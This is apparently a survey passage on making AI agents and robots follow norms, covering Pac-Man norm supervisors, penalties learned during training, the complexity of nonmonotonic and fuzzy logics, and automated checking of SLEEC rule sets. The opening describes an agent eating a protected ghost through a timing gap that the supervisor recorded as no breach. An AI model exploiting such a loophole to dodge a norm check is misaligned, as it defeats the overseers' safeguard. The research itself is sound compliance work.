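A "vegetarian" version, which protects only the blue ghost, revealed a different fault. If the agent and the blue ghost enter a power pellet's cell at the same moment, the ghost becomes frightened first and the agent can then eat it. The ghost was not frightened when the agent chose its move, so the prohibition did not apply and the supervisor recorded no breach, even though the agent had eaten the ghost that the norm was meant to protect.

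### How permitted steps lead to an unavoidable breach

The supervisor examines only the next move. Entering a narrow passage and continuing along it breaks no norm, but once a frightened ghost has appeared at each end, the agent has no compliant move left. Governatori and Rotolo proved in 2008 that an agent can sometimes comply only by preventing a situation from arising, which may mean changing its plans.

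The same problem arises at busy junctions. Suppose a car must not stop in a junction and must not hit the vehicle in front. Neither norm forbids entering while traffic is moving, but if the queue ahead then stops, the car has to break one of them. Traffic codes often deal with this by adding a norm against entering a junction until the exit is clear.

Neufeld and colleagues tried the same remedy by forbidding the agent to enter danger zones while a ghost is near. In 100 vegetarian games, this reduced the number of blue ghosts eaten from one to none. In 1,000 games with a better-trained agent, the agent ate no blue ghosts with or without the extra norm, so the experiment does not show how much the norm helps.

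Broader versions protected the ghosts, but the agent rarely or never won. One forbade the agent to enter the cells with power pellets, so that the ghosts would never become frightened. The agent ate no ghosts but won only 13.9% of its games, although it could have won without touching a power pellet. Another closed off whole regions around the power pellets. The agent never won because those regions contained food pellets it needed.

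The low success rate of the first version comes partly from separating the filter from the policy, which does not take the ban into account. If the policy ranks north highest and the supervisor removes it, the second-best move may be to stop. In the next position the policy still ranks north highest, the supervisor still forbids it, and the agent stays there until a ghost moves away or catches it. This agent makes no plan, whereas a program that checks a complete plan before acting, as Olson and colleagues' does, might detect a blocked route in advance.

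### Training the agent on violations

An agent can learn to avoid traps if it is penalized for breaking norms during training. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses the supervisor for this purpose. The theorem prover's conclusions help determine when to punish the agent, instead of being used to remove forbidden actions.

This first version could not handle contrary-to-duty obligations, and it had no general way to tell which of two non-compliant actions was worse. In 2024, Neufeld proposed counting the violations each action causes, so that an agent with no compliant option can learn to prefer the action that causes fewer. Neufeld also described how to build a table-like "normative filter" beforehand to avoid running the prover at every step.

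One of the 2022 experiments suggests another reason to involve norms in training. The researchers allowed the agent to eat any ghost after it had broken the vegan norm. In 1,000 games, it broke the norm 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. The researchers think the extra points taught the agent to approach ghosts, which led it into more traps. They suggest withholding points earned through a breach. Their explanation is plausible, but the difference between 55 breaches and the earlier 43 is small enough to be due to chance.

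Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, extended training on violations to neural networks. Their "normative restraining bolts" consist of a violation condition for each norm, written in temporal logic, and a number of points to deduct whenever the condition is met. For a duty to do α when β holds, the condition is

◇(β ∧ ¬α)

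which means that at some moment β holds and the agent does not do α. A small automaton keeps track of each condition, and the network receives the automaton's state along with the state of the game. The agent can therefore learn a duty with a deadline, because its input includes whether the duty is still open.

The method punishes breaches rather than rewarding compliance because an agent also complies with a norm whenever the norm does not apply. If compliance were rewarded, the agent could collect rewards by prolonging the game and doing nothing useful.

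### What followed in 2025 and 2026

The 2026 experiments used two standard training methods, DQN and PPO, in a smaller maze where ghosts are harder to avoid. Without punishments, the agents ate an average of 3.6 to 3.7 ghosts per game. Punishments reduced the average to 0.009 for DQN and 0.005 for PPO.

These rates are lower than the supervisor's 0.02 to 0.04, but the comparison does not show how much training on violations contributed, because the supervised agents used a simpler learning method and practised for only 250 games, while the new agents trained for millions of steps. Nobody has reported results for the supervisor applied to one of these networks.

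Neufeld and colleagues also compared their agents with two methods from 2025. "Policy fixes", by Adam and Eiter, uses answer set programming to plan small changes to a trained agent's decisions so that it complies. OFTEN-DEEPRL, by Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, builds such fixes into neural network policies. Both need an abstract model of how the game works, whereas the restraining bolts need only the violation conditions.

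| Method | Breaches per game, vegan | Breaches per game, vegetarian |
|---|---|---|
| Restraining bolts with PPO | 0.005 | 0.024 |
| Restraining bolts with DQN | 0.009 | 0.053 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Policy fixes | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The new method performs clearly better on the vegan norm, but the DQN version does slightly worse than both older methods on the vegetarian norm.

Conflicting norms were harder. The researchers combined the vegan norm with a higher-ranked duty to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points, so the best an agent can do is eat exactly one. PPO came close, averaging 1.03 ghosts per game and missing the deadline in fewer than 4% of games. DQN missed the deadline in 41% of games and won only 18%. Both agents had the same norms and ranking, so nobody could have predicted from the rule base which agent would follow it.

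Punishments also change what it means for one norm to outrank another. A 2025 method by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan calculates the punishments needed to enforce a strict ranking of norms, with the agent's own task always last. The 2026 paper explains why this can go wrong for a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. Because every trip carries some risk, the car complies best by staying in the garage.

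The researchers therefore loosened the order. They searched for punishments that maximize a weighted sum of the game score and the compliance with each norm, in which each step up in rank multiplies a norm's weight by a number *b*, set to 10. A large drop in breaches of a minor norm can outweigh a small rise in breaches of a major one. This is more realistic than a parked car, but it turns the superiority relation into a numerical trade-off between norms. For a real car, *b* would help determine how much extra collision risk is acceptable in return for better compliance with lesser norms, which is a question for legislators as much as for engineers.

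### Choosing between a filter and training

A filter is easier to change and to question than a trained agent. An engineer can add a norm to the supervisor and it applies from the next move, while a trained agent has to learn again, which can take a lot of computation. For each set of norms, the 2026 search tried 100 combinations of punishments and trained five agents for each. Training one agent for 20 million steps took about five hours on a single processor core, so a set whose agents each need that many steps would take about 2,500 hours of processor time.

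The supervisor can also show which rule excluded an action. A trained network provides no such record, so its designers cannot tell why it turned left, even if they know the punishment for each breach. A low breach rate in testing also does not guarantee that the agent will comply in a new situation. If its atoms are correct, the supervisor never allows a forbidden move while a compliant one exists.

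Training is better than a step-by-step filter at avoiding traps, situations where every option is wrong, because a filter can avoid a trap only if somebody foresees it and writes a norm against it. For a machine that moves among people, it seems best to combine the two, so that training keeps the machine out of traps and the filter blocks any forbidden actions it still attempts. The agent that avoided ghosts and also had a supervisor is modest evidence for this. The machine should train with the filter on, so that its policy learns to find another route when its preferred move is blocked.

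Both methods depend on correctly identifying which atoms are true. The 2026 experiments assume that a separate function does this, and Neufeld and colleagues warn that its errors would lead to undeserved or missing punishments. A filter with the same errors would block harmless actions and allow forbidden ones.

Perception caused errors even in Pac-Man. When the agents had to learn from images of the game, they broke the vegan norm about once in 1,000 games and the vegetarian norm about once in ten. They broke the vegetarian norm more often because the network had difficulty distinguishing the pale shades of orange and blue that frightened ghosts turn.

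## How rule counts and reasoning time grow

In the Pac-Man experiments, the theorem prover SPINdle needed about a millisecond per move, but it had only a few norms to apply. A statute can yield hundreds of rules, and a longer rule base slows some logics much more than others. To compare them, computer scientists ask how the time for the hardest cases grows with the length of the input. They sort problems into complexity classes:

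- A problem takes linear time if doubling the input roughly doubles the time.
- A problem is in NP if a program can quickly check a proposed answer, even if finding one takes a long search. With 30 yes-or-no atoms there are about a billion combinations to search, and each extra atom doubles the number. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and most computer scientists believe that no method solves all of them quickly.
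- A problem is in co-NP if a program can quickly check a counterexample. For example, one answer set without a certain duty refutes the claim that every answer set contains it.
- At the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, even checking a proposed answer can require solving NP-complete problems.
- A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every case. It is still semi-decidable if some program eventually confirms every "yes", though it may run forever when the answer is "no".

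### Why checking an assumption is expensive

Gottlob (1992), in *Complexity Results for Nonmonotonic Logics*, showed that three questions about propositional default logic, the version without variables, are at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy: whether a theory has an extension, whether some extension contains a given conclusion, and whether every extension does. Stillman (1992), in *The Complexity of Propositional Default Logics*, showed that the last two questions are just as hard when every default is "normal", meaning that its justification repeats its consequent.

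The difficulty comes from the justifications. To apply the default a : d / o, the robot must check that nothing it accepts contradicts d, "the user is dressed". If it accepts only simple facts, it can look for ¬d among them. But default logic allows any formula as a fact, such as "she is in the bath or in bed" or "if the nurse has left, she is dressed or asleep". The robot then has to find truth values for the atoms that make d and all these formulas true, which is an NP-complete problem. A new fact can change the result, so the robot may have to repeat the search for each default and each guessed extension.

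Answer set programming avoids this search. To evaluate "not *h*", a solver only checks whether *h* is in the guessed set. In programs without disjunction, where no rule has "or" in its conclusion, testing a guess is therefore fast, and deciding whether an answer set exists is NP-complete. A rule such as "the robot ought to tell the nurse or the daughter" can bring back the second-level difficulty.

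Sceptical reasoning can still be hard when the facts are simple, because there may be too many extensions. Each unranked conflict, like the one between a request and privacy, can double the number of extensions, so 20 independent conflicts can produce 1,048,576. A good solver can treat unrelated conflicts separately, but it may have to search many combinations when the outcome of one conflict affects another. Maher notes in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* that sceptical default reasoning is co-NP-hard even if every fact is an atom or its negation and the defaults have a very simple form.

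### How defeasible logic avoids the search

Maher proved in 2001 that a program can compute every conclusion of a propositional defeasible theory in linear time. His algorithm shortens the rules as it learns what it can and cannot prove:

1. When it proves a statement, it deletes that statement from the premises of every rule.
2. When it establishes that it cannot prove a statement, it deletes every rule that has the statement as a premise.
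3. A rule with no premises left provides a tentative reason for its conclusion.
4. The algorithm accepts the conclusion once no rules for the opposite remain.

Three of the curtain rules are (a ⇒ o), (a, ¬d ⇒ n) and (n ⇒ s). If the robot's only fact is *a*, that the user has asked, the algorithm deletes *a* from the first two rules, and the first then provides a reason for *o*. No fact or rule supports ¬d, so the algorithm deletes the second rule. No remaining rule supports *n*, so it accepts *o* and deletes the third rule.

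These rules contain four premises, and the algorithm deletes each one at most once. In a longer rule base, the work grows in proportion to the number of premises. The program needs a list of where each statement occurs so that it doesn't have to search the rule base again after every deletion.

The algorithm works on rules without a superiority relation, so Maher first translates the priorities into extra rules, using up to four rules for each original one and two for each priority. The full curtain example has four rules and two priorities, so it becomes at most 20 rules. Other preparatory steps add more, but the total still grows only in proportion to the size of the original rule set.

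Defeasible logic is this fast partly because it restricts premises and conclusions to single statements and their negations. An engineer therefore can't write a rule that concludes "tell the nurse or the daughter". The logic also never explores alternative extensions, since two unranked rules that conflict block each other.

The third cost is that standard defeasible logic doesn't detect loops. Take the earlier loop between alarm and distress:

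- alarm ⇒ distress
- distress ⇒ alarm

Alarm and distress each depend on the other, so without other evidence the logic can neither prove them nor establish that they are unprovable. If another rule forbids the robot to open the curtains when the user is alarmed, the robot can't discard that rule. The logic then reaches no conclusion when a calm, dressed user asks for open curtains, unless the rule for her request has priority. An answer set solver would treat both alarm and distress as false and derive the duty to open the curtains.

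This is a good trade-off for most norms because the missing alternatives matter mainly before deployment, when designers can use a slower solver to find conflicts. A loop is more dangerous because it can disable a correct rule.

There is little evidence of how fast these systems reason over large sets of real norms. SPINdle's millisecond result comes from Pac-Man, and the tests of fuzzy answer set solvers used puzzles. Maher's proof shows how reasoning time grows but does not give the time for a particular rule base, so a team building a car that needs 20 verdicts a second still has to measure whether each takes less than 50 milliseconds.

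### How variables multiply the rules

The linear result applies to rules without variables, but norms are usually general. Maher's example has five rules about birds, four of which contain a variable X. One of these is that X normally flies if X is a bird. If the only animals are Tweety and Ethel, the program replaces X with each name, and the five rules become nine. The single priority between two rules becomes four priorities, two of which have no effect because they compare a rule about Tweety with a rule about Ethel.

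The number of copies grows much faster when a rule has several variables. Consider a norm that a robot must not tell a visitor about a resident's medical condition. In a home with 50 residents, 100 visitors and 20 conditions, this norm has 50 × 100 × 20 = 100,000 copies. If it also depends on the hour of the day, it has 2.4 million. If the program doesn't specify which names refer to people and which to illnesses, each of the original three variables can take any of the 170 names. That makes 170³ = 4,913,000 copies, most of them meaningless, such as a ban on telling diabetes about a visitor.

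A rule with *v* variables has up to N^v copies for N objects. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020), which proposes a version of defeasible logic for large-scale use, therefore reports linear complexity for theories without variables but exponential complexity for arbitrary ones. The exponent is the number of variables in a rule, not the number of rules or residents. Norms rarely need many variables, so this worst case is less of a concern.

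A robot that answers one question at a time can avoid most of the copies. When a particular visitor asks about a particular resident's diabetes, the question fills in all three variables, leaving one copy. Modern answer set solvers also leave out copies whose conditions can never hold. But a program that searches for conflicts in advance has no question to fill in the variables, so it may have to consider far more copies.

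### When the reasoning may never finish

Replacing variables with names works only if there are finitely many objects. Suppose that under a norm, anyone may appeal against a decision and every appeal leads to a new decision. The rules then describe an endless series of decisions, so the program can't list them all.

Ordinary first-order logic, which is classical logic with variables, is semi-decidable. A program that tries every possible proof eventually finds one if it exists, but may search forever if it does not. A default rule makes this much worse because its justification requires that no proof of the contrary exists, which an endless search can never confirm. Reiter showed in his 1980 article that first-order default logic is not even semi-decidable, so no program can be guaranteed to confirm every conclusion that follows. First-order defeasible logic remains semi-decidable, according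 to Maher.

Researchers in machine ethics took up this problem early. Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considered how a computer might apply Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which tells us to act only on a maxim, or personal rule of action, that we could will as a universal law. Kant's theory seemed promising because it offers a procedure for testing maxims. Powers described three versions of the test: one checks a maxim for plain consistency, one adds commonsense reasoning, and one checks whether the maxim fits into a coherent system with others.

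The commonsense version uses nonmonotonic logic. Dyoub and colleagues explain that a default rule can state the conditions that would defeat a maxim. In the earlier *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers warned that a rule-based Kantian machine might need nonmonotonic inference, and listed this among the challenges to the whole approach. A plain consistency test is also weak, because it might forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves.

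The warning matters because, by Reiter's result, a Kantian machine that reasons about all possible agents and circumstances may never be able to confirm that nothing defeats a maxim. It matters less for a care robot with a fixed list of residents, rooms and actions, because its reasoning may be slow but will finish. Dyoub and colleagues report that Powers's three versions remained abstract proposals without an implementation, although other researchers later formalized the categorical imperative in answer set programming.

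Degrees of truth can also make reasoning undecidable. Description logics are languages for defining terms and their relations, such as "a carer is a person who looks after some resident". In 2011, Franz Baader and Rafael Peñaloza proved that some fuzzy description logics are undecidable if "and" multiplies degrees and the definitions may refer to each other freely. Marco Cerami and Umberto Straccia proved a similar result for Łukasiewicz's version of "and". Repeated arithmetic on degrees can produce infinitely many values, which can encode a problem that no program can solve.

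These logics become decidable again if degrees are limited to a fixed, finite set, such as tenths. This seems to lose little for norms, since nobody can tell distress of 0.61 from distress of 0.62. Undecidability doesn't affect a system like the fuzzy curtain robot, which only calculates a score from its readings, but it would affect someone who wanted to prove that a large set of fuzzy legal definitions is consistent.

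### Translating norms into classical logic

Restricting what a norm can express can also keep reasoning manageable. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) introduces a lightweight deontic logic in which an obligation or prohibition applies to a single atom or to another norm, but never to a combination. An engineer can write "the robot ought to close the curtains, and it ought to explain", but not "the robot ought to close the curtains or explain".

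This restriction lets a program treat "it is obligatory to open the curtains" as just another atom, because none of these simple norms logically implies a different one. For each conditional norm, the program adds one classical formula:

norm ∧ condition → duty

It can then pass everything to a solver for classical propositional logic. Checking a set of norms and facts for consistency is NP-complete, just as it is for propositional formulas. The check is slow in the worst case, but such solvers often handle very large practical problems.

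The logic lets an act be both obligatory and forbidden without a contradiction. To choose an action, the machine gives each norm a weight and looks for the decision whose violations have the lowest total weight. In the curtain rule, we can give the request a weight of 1, privacy 2 and distress 3. For an undressed, calm user, opening the curtains has a violation weight of 2 and leaving them closed has a weight of 1, so they stay closed. If she is highly distressed, leaving them closed has a weight of 1 + 3 = 4, so the robot opens them.

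The exception changes the decision without withdrawing the prohibition, so the log would record a privacy violation each time the robot correctly opened the curtains for a distressed user, which would confuse an auditor. Weights also add up, so three trivial norms of weight 1 would outweigh privacy. Engesser and Ciabattoni acknowledge that designers have to choose weights carefully when several norms interact.

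Their logic also includes beliefs, which affect how hard it is to find the best decision. In their example, a car ought to move right for an emergency vehicle (weight 1) but must not move right if a cyclist is there (weight 2). If the car doesn't know whether there is a cyclist, moving right could violate the norm with weight 2, while staying violates the norm with weight 1. Assuming the worst, the car stays, although moving would have been better if there was no cyclist.

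The mismatch disappears if the norm forbids moving right whenever the car *cannot rule out* a cyclist, because the car can check that condition itself. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that a program can efficiently translate the choice into weighted partial MaxSAT if all the norms depend on the machine's own beliefs in this way, those beliefs are correct, and every available decision is consistent with the facts. Weighted partial MaxSAT is a standard optimization problem in which a solver satisfies all the compulsory formulas and minimizes the total weight of the optional ones it breaks.

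The requirement of correct beliefs is hard for a real car to meet. If the camera misses the cyclist, the solver receives a false belief and will find the best decision for an empty lane.

### How fuzzy rule bases grow

In a fuzzy system the number of rules often becomes a problem before the computing time does. Suppose each condition has *k* labels, such as low, medium and high. One condition needs *k* rules. A second condition splits each of these into *k* cases, which makes k², and so on. A table that covers every combination of *n* conditions therefore needs kⁿ rules:

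| Conditions | Rules with 3 labels | Rules with 5 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 25 |
| 4 | 81 | 625 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 9,765,625 |

Assadi and Inverardi count up to 3⁵ = 243 rules for their curtain robot, but the robot has only four conditions. The extra factor of 3 comes from counting the possible outputs of low, medium and high distress. Each combination of conditions should have only one output, so the correct number is 3⁴ = 81, and their algorithm loops over 81 combinations. If a program used all 243 rules, each combination would support all three outputs equally, and every user would get a distress score of (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.5.

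A computer can evaluate 59,049 such rules quickly. If each reading belongs to at most two labels, no more than 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules have any weight at a given moment. People have the harder task of choosing each rule's output. At one minute per rule, ten conditions would take 984 hours, and few experts could give consistent answers about cases that differ in one label out of ten. This limit affects ordinary systems too, and encoding the norms themselves takes additional work.

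Designers can reduce the number of rules by arranging them in layers. One small table combines pulse and blood pressure into "physical strain", another combines strain with temperature, and so on. If each table takes two inputs, *n* conditions need (*n* − 1) × *k*² rules. With three labels per input (*k* = 3), four conditions need 27 rules instead of 81, and ten need 81 instead of 59,049.

Layering reduces the number of rules by discarding information between layers. Suppose a fast pulse with normal blood pressure and a normal pulse with high blood pressure both count as medium strain. If the user also has a high temperature, a fever probably explains the fast pulse, but it explains the high blood pressure less well. The next table can't treat the two cases differently because it receives only "medium strain". Layers work best when the intermediate term means something to the experts and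 they would ignore the details behind it anyway.

When a program learns the rules from examples, people judge cases instead of writing rules. But 1,000 judged cases can cover at most 1.7% of the 59,049 combinations, so the program has to extend its rules to the rest. The missing combinations are likely to be the unusual ones, where a norm's exceptions matter most.

Dyoub and colleagues favour inductive logic programming, which learns readable logical rules from a few examples and existing background knowledge. They describe two systems that learned when one action should take precedence over another. MedEthEx advises on medical dilemmas, and EthEl reminds elderly patients to take their medication. A person can read and correct the learned rules, unlike the inside of a neural network. But someone still has to supply the right answers for the examples, and a short, readable rule can be wrong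 about cases unlike any of the examples.

### Which limits matter for a working system

A slow worst case matters little if the input is sure to stay small. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) illustrates this with a salad bar, where five ingredients give only 32 combinations. Once the user has asked, the curtain rule has three conditions, counting the dark room, so an engineer could work out the answers for all eight situations in advance and store them in a table.

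The same work points out that many NP-hard problems are slow to solve only when one particular part of the input is large. For norms, that part is often the number of unranked conflicts. A rule base with 1,000 rules and three such conflicts may be easier to reason with than one with 100 rules and 30 conflicts that affect each other. Ranking the norms therefore speeds up reasoning and also settles what the machine should do.

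Time limits are harder to avoid in a machine that has to act at once. A solver that runs out of time can return the best decision it has found so far, but a decision that is nearly optimal by total weight may still break a serious norm. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* describes a hypothetical dilemma in which the best action has a moral value of 100 and the best approximation reaches only 50, and notes that someone would have to justify accepting that gap. For a car or a care robot, it seems safer to make the most serious norms compulsory, so that the solver can never break them to satisfy other norms, and to specify in advance what the machine does if the solver finds no answer in time.

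## Checking a rule base for errors

Even a compulsory norm gives no protection if an engineer encodes it wrongly, so engineers check rule bases in two ways. Verification tests whether the rule base has stated formal properties, such as having no conflicting duties, and validation tests whether it matches what experts or the law intend. Exceptions make both harder, because a rule added later can invalidate a property that an engineer has already proved.

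### How one new rule undoes a proof

Suppose the curtain robot's rule base contains only the rules for the request and for privacy:

- r1: a ⇒ o
- r2: a, ¬d ⇒ n
- r2 > r1

An engineer wants to prove that the robot must keep the curtains closed whenever an undressed user asks it to open them. In that situation r2 applies and defeats r1, the only rule for the opposite conclusion, so the property holds. A colleague then adds r3 for distress (a, ¬d, h ⇒ o) and ranks it above r2. The old rules haven't changed and the new one is reasonable, but the property no longer holds for an undressed user who is highly distressed.

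Classical logic is monotonic, so a classical proof of *n* would still have held after the addition. A defeasible proof depends on the whole rule base, and it fails when someone adds a contrary rule that it does not counter.

Testing individual situations also soon becomes impractical, because *n* independent exceptions produce 2ⁿ combinations of facts. A person checking one combination a minute would need about 17 hours for ten exceptions and about two years, without a break, for twenty. Testing each exception separately would miss faults, because exceptions interact. The distress rule, for instance, changes the outcome only when the user is undressed.

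### A robot whose patient refuses her medicine

In *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, Dyoub and Lisi check a small fuzzy rule base in both ways. A care robot brings a competent adult her medicine and she refuses it. The robot has to accept her decision or try again. It receives two scores from 0 to 10, for the severity of her illness and for her mental condition, and grades each with three fuzzy terms. Three rules then give the risk of physical harm:

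| Severity | Mental condition good | Average | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low risk | Low risk | Low risk |
| Medium | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| High | Medium risk | High risk | High risk |

Three more rules determine the action. At low risk the robot accepts the refusal, at medium risk it tries again later, and at high risk it tries again immediately. Each of the six rules has a certainty factor between 0 and 1, which expresses how strongly the experts believe the rule.

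The first three rules join several cases with "or". Splitting them gives one rule for each of the nine cells in the table, and the three action rules bring the total to 12. Dyoub and Lisi turn the 12 rules into a fuzzy Petri net, a graph with two kinds of node. A "place" stands for a condition or conclusion, such as "severity is low", and can hold a token with a degree of truth. A "transition" stands for a rule. When all the places leading into a transition hold tokens, the transition fires and puts a token in the place for the rule's conclusion.

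A second graph, the reachability graph, records which places can fill up after which firings. An engineer searches it for four kinds of error:

- **Incompleteness:** a rule needs a condition that nothing supplies, or draws a conclusion that nothing uses.
- **Inconsistency:** the rules lead from the same conditions to contradictory conclusions.
- **Circularity:** a chain of rules leads back to its own starting point.
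- **Redundancy:** a rule repeats another, or a more general rule already covers it.

Dyoub and Lisi report no incompleteness, circularity or redundancy in their 12 rules. However, their published graph starts from a single case, a patient with low severity and a good mental condition. It uses only two of the rules, one to infer that the risk is low and another to infer that the refusal should be accepted, so it provides no evidence about the other ten.

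The verdict is still right, and the model is small enough to confirm this by eye. Each cell of the table has exactly one risk level, each risk level has one action, and no action leads back to a risk. Inconsistency is harder to rule out because a score can belong partly to "medium" and partly to "high", so the robot can have some support for two different actions at once. Dyoub and Lisi mention that such overlaps may point to an inconsistency, but they do not say when an overlap counts as an error.

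These four tests also assume that rules have no exceptions. Applied to the curtain rules, the inconsistency test would flag r1 and r2, because an undressed user's request triggers both rules and their conclusions are opposite duties. The redundancy test would flag r3, because r1 reaches the same conclusion from fewer conditions. An engineer who deleted r3 as redundant would remove the exception for distress. A checker for defeasible rules must therefore account for the superiority relation before reporting either error.

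### Comparing the model with the experts' version

To validate the robot's model, Dyoub and Lisi compare it with a "validation referent", a second model in the same format that domain experts help to build. The comparison showed that the robot's model lacked the long-term consequences of not taking the medicine, which the experts considered relevant. In the experts' version, the robot accepts a refusal at low risk only if the long-term consequences are also low. Otherwise it tries again later.

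The first model would have let a patient skip a drug that has no noticeable effect today but prevents a stroke in ten years. No structural check could have found this gap, because the table was complete for the two factors it contained.

Dyoub and Lisi added the missing factor and rule, then ran two numerical tests with values from a domain expert. A conclusion's degree of truth is the smallest degree among the rule's conditions, multiplied by the rule's certainty factor.

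In the first test, the patient's severity is high to degree 0.9 and her mental condition is bad to degree 0.8. The degree of "high risk" has to exceed 0.70. The rule's certainty factor is 0.90, so the result is

min(0.9, 0.8) × 0.90 = 0.72

and the model passes.

In the second test, severity is medium to degree 0.9, mental condition is good to degree 0.8, and the long-term consequences are medium to degree 0.8. The degree of "try again later" has to exceed 0.70. This takes two rules, each with a certainty factor of 0.80:

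low risk: min(0.9, 0.8) × 0.80 = 0.64

try again later: min(0.64, 0.8) × 0.80 = 0.512

The paper reports 0.64, which leaves out the second rule's certainty factor. The model fails either way, and Dyoub and Lisi conclude that it contains semantic errors that need correcting.

But no patient could pass this test. Even if all three conditions were true to degree 1, the two factors would limit the result to 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. The other way to reach the same action, through medium risk, is limited to 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56. The experts' model has the same factors, so it fails the test too. An engineer could search the robot's rules for a long time without finding the mistake, which is that the expert's required value contradicts the expert's certainty factors. For the model to pass with these inputs, the two factors, if equal, would each have to exceed about 0.935.

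The same thing happens whenever rules with certainty factors form a chain. If every factor is 0.9, the conclusion's certainty can be at most 0.729 after three rules and 0.656 after four. An engineer who splits one rule into two steps therefore lowers the result without changing the norm. Statutes often run through several definitions before they reach a duty, so a cut-off that suits a short provision could prevent a longer one from applying.

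Unequal limits can also favour one action. In the revised model, "accept" can reach 0.56, "try again later" 0.64 and "try again now" 0.855. Suppose a patient's severity is half medium and half high, her mental condition is half good and half average, and the long-term consequences are low. Her readings support all three risk levels equally, but after the certainty factors are applied, the actions score 0.28, 0.28 and about 0.43. If the finished system chose the action with the highest score, it would choose "try again now". Dyoub and Lisi had implemented only the risk assessment, so how the system would choose an action was still undecided.

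### Finding conflicts between SLEEC rules

*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) presents another automated checker for SLEEC rules. It translates the rules into a process algebra, a formal language for events and their timing. A program called a model checker then looks for pairs of rules that conflict or repeat each other.

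*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* applies this method to two rules for the assistive robot ALMI:

- When a smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds one minute later. The robot has to call by the third minute but may not call before the fourth. Either rule looks reasonable alone, and they conflict only if the alarm sounds soon after the fall. (The paper says within three minutes. By the times in the rules, the limit is two, because an alarm after two and a half minutes leaves half a minute to call once the ban ends.)

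The proposed repair shortens the ban to one minute. This removes the conflict, but the robot may then override a refusal after a minute even when there is no smoke. An exception for smoke, or a priority for the first rule, would have kept the four-minute ban in all other cases. A checker that tests only for conflicts would accept all three repairs.

Getir Yaman's method can also check a robot's design against its rules. In one design, ALMI finished its current task before it responded to an emergency. The checker produced a sequence of events in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal. Three minutes pass before the robot abandons the ingredients and two more before it calls for help, which breaks the four-minute limit.

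Checking pairs is not enough when three rules interact. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, give an example with curtains:

1. When a dressed user asks, open the curtains within 30 minutes.
2. When a dressed user asks, signal that the curtains will open.
3. After the signal, open the curtains within 20 minutes.

The first rule is redundant because the other two together already require the robot to open the curtains within 20 minutes. Neither makes it redundant alone, so comparing the rules in pairs would miss this. If the limit in the third rule were 40 minutes, the first rule would no longer be redundant.

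Their tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, checks all the rules together. It turns each "unless" clause into a condition of its rule and translates the result into logical formulas about events and times. A solver then searches for a sequence of events that satisfies the formulas. To test whether the first curtain rule is redundant, for example, the solver searches for a sequence that obeys the other two rules and breaks the first. None exists, so the rule is redundant, and the tool highlights the parts of the rules that make it so.

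Feng and colleagues tried it on nine systems, including care robots, a drone that treats tree diseases and a self-driving car. Ethicists, lawyers, engineers and others wrote 233 rules for them, 15 to 39 per system. Checking each system took less than 50 seconds on a laptop.

| Fault | Meaning | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Triggering the rule always leads to a breach | 0 |
| Situational conflict | Triggering it leads to a breach in some situations | 20 |
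| Redundancy | Other rules already require the same thing | 8 |
| Over-restrictiveness | The rules prevent something that the system should do | 2 |
| Insufficiency | The rules allow something that they should prevent | 38 |

These numbers add up to 68, although the paper's abstract gives 62. They exclude six further warnings of insufficiency that the rule writers rejected as spurious.

The conflicts are the best evidence for the tool, because the writers had reviewed the rules by hand and missed these conflicts. Each involved only two or three rules and depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 conditions the robot could measure. The dressing robot's rules have 39 "unless" clauses, which would create about 550 billion combinations if all were independent. A person reading through the rules is unlikely to try a combination that reveals a conflict.

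The people who wrote the rules and judged the warnings in the evaluation also co-wrote the paper, although they worked separately from the tool's developers. There was no control group, so nobody knows how many of these faults another careful review would have found. The method also leaves out one class of situational conflicts, so a rule base may contain conflicts even when the tool reports none.

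The writers added a rule in 60% of their corrections. Each added rule can overturn something that an earlier check established, so they need to run every check again. This is easy because a run takes under a minute, and it seems the most practical answer to the problem of piecemeal checking. People take longer to understand the results, so *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to help them interpret and resolve the conflicts that a checker reports.

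### Generating test cases from a statute

Tax and benefit laws can have far more rules than a care robot, and mistakes in them affect many people. Bugs in Phoenix, the Canadian government's payroll system, caused pay problems for more than half of its civil servants. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) describes a tool that generates test cases for programs in Catala, the language for statutes.

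They explain it with a simplified income tax. The rate is normally 20%, but it is 10% for households that earn at most $10,000 and 15% for those with three or more children. The tool runs the program on one household and records which conditions were true or false along the way. It then reverses the last condition, asks a solver for a household that fits, and runs the program again. It repeats this until it has tried every route through the program:

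| Income | Children | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 10% rate, no tax |
| $0 | 3 | Conflict between 10% and 15% |
| $10,000.01 | 2 | 20% rate, $2,000 tax |
| $10,000.01 | 3 | 15% rate, $1,500 tax |

Four cases are enough for countless possible incomes because all households on the same route get their rate in the same way. The second case shows that the invented law does not specify which exception takes priority. Goutagny and colleagues leave that decision to lawyers, who might choose the rate that is better for the taxpayer.

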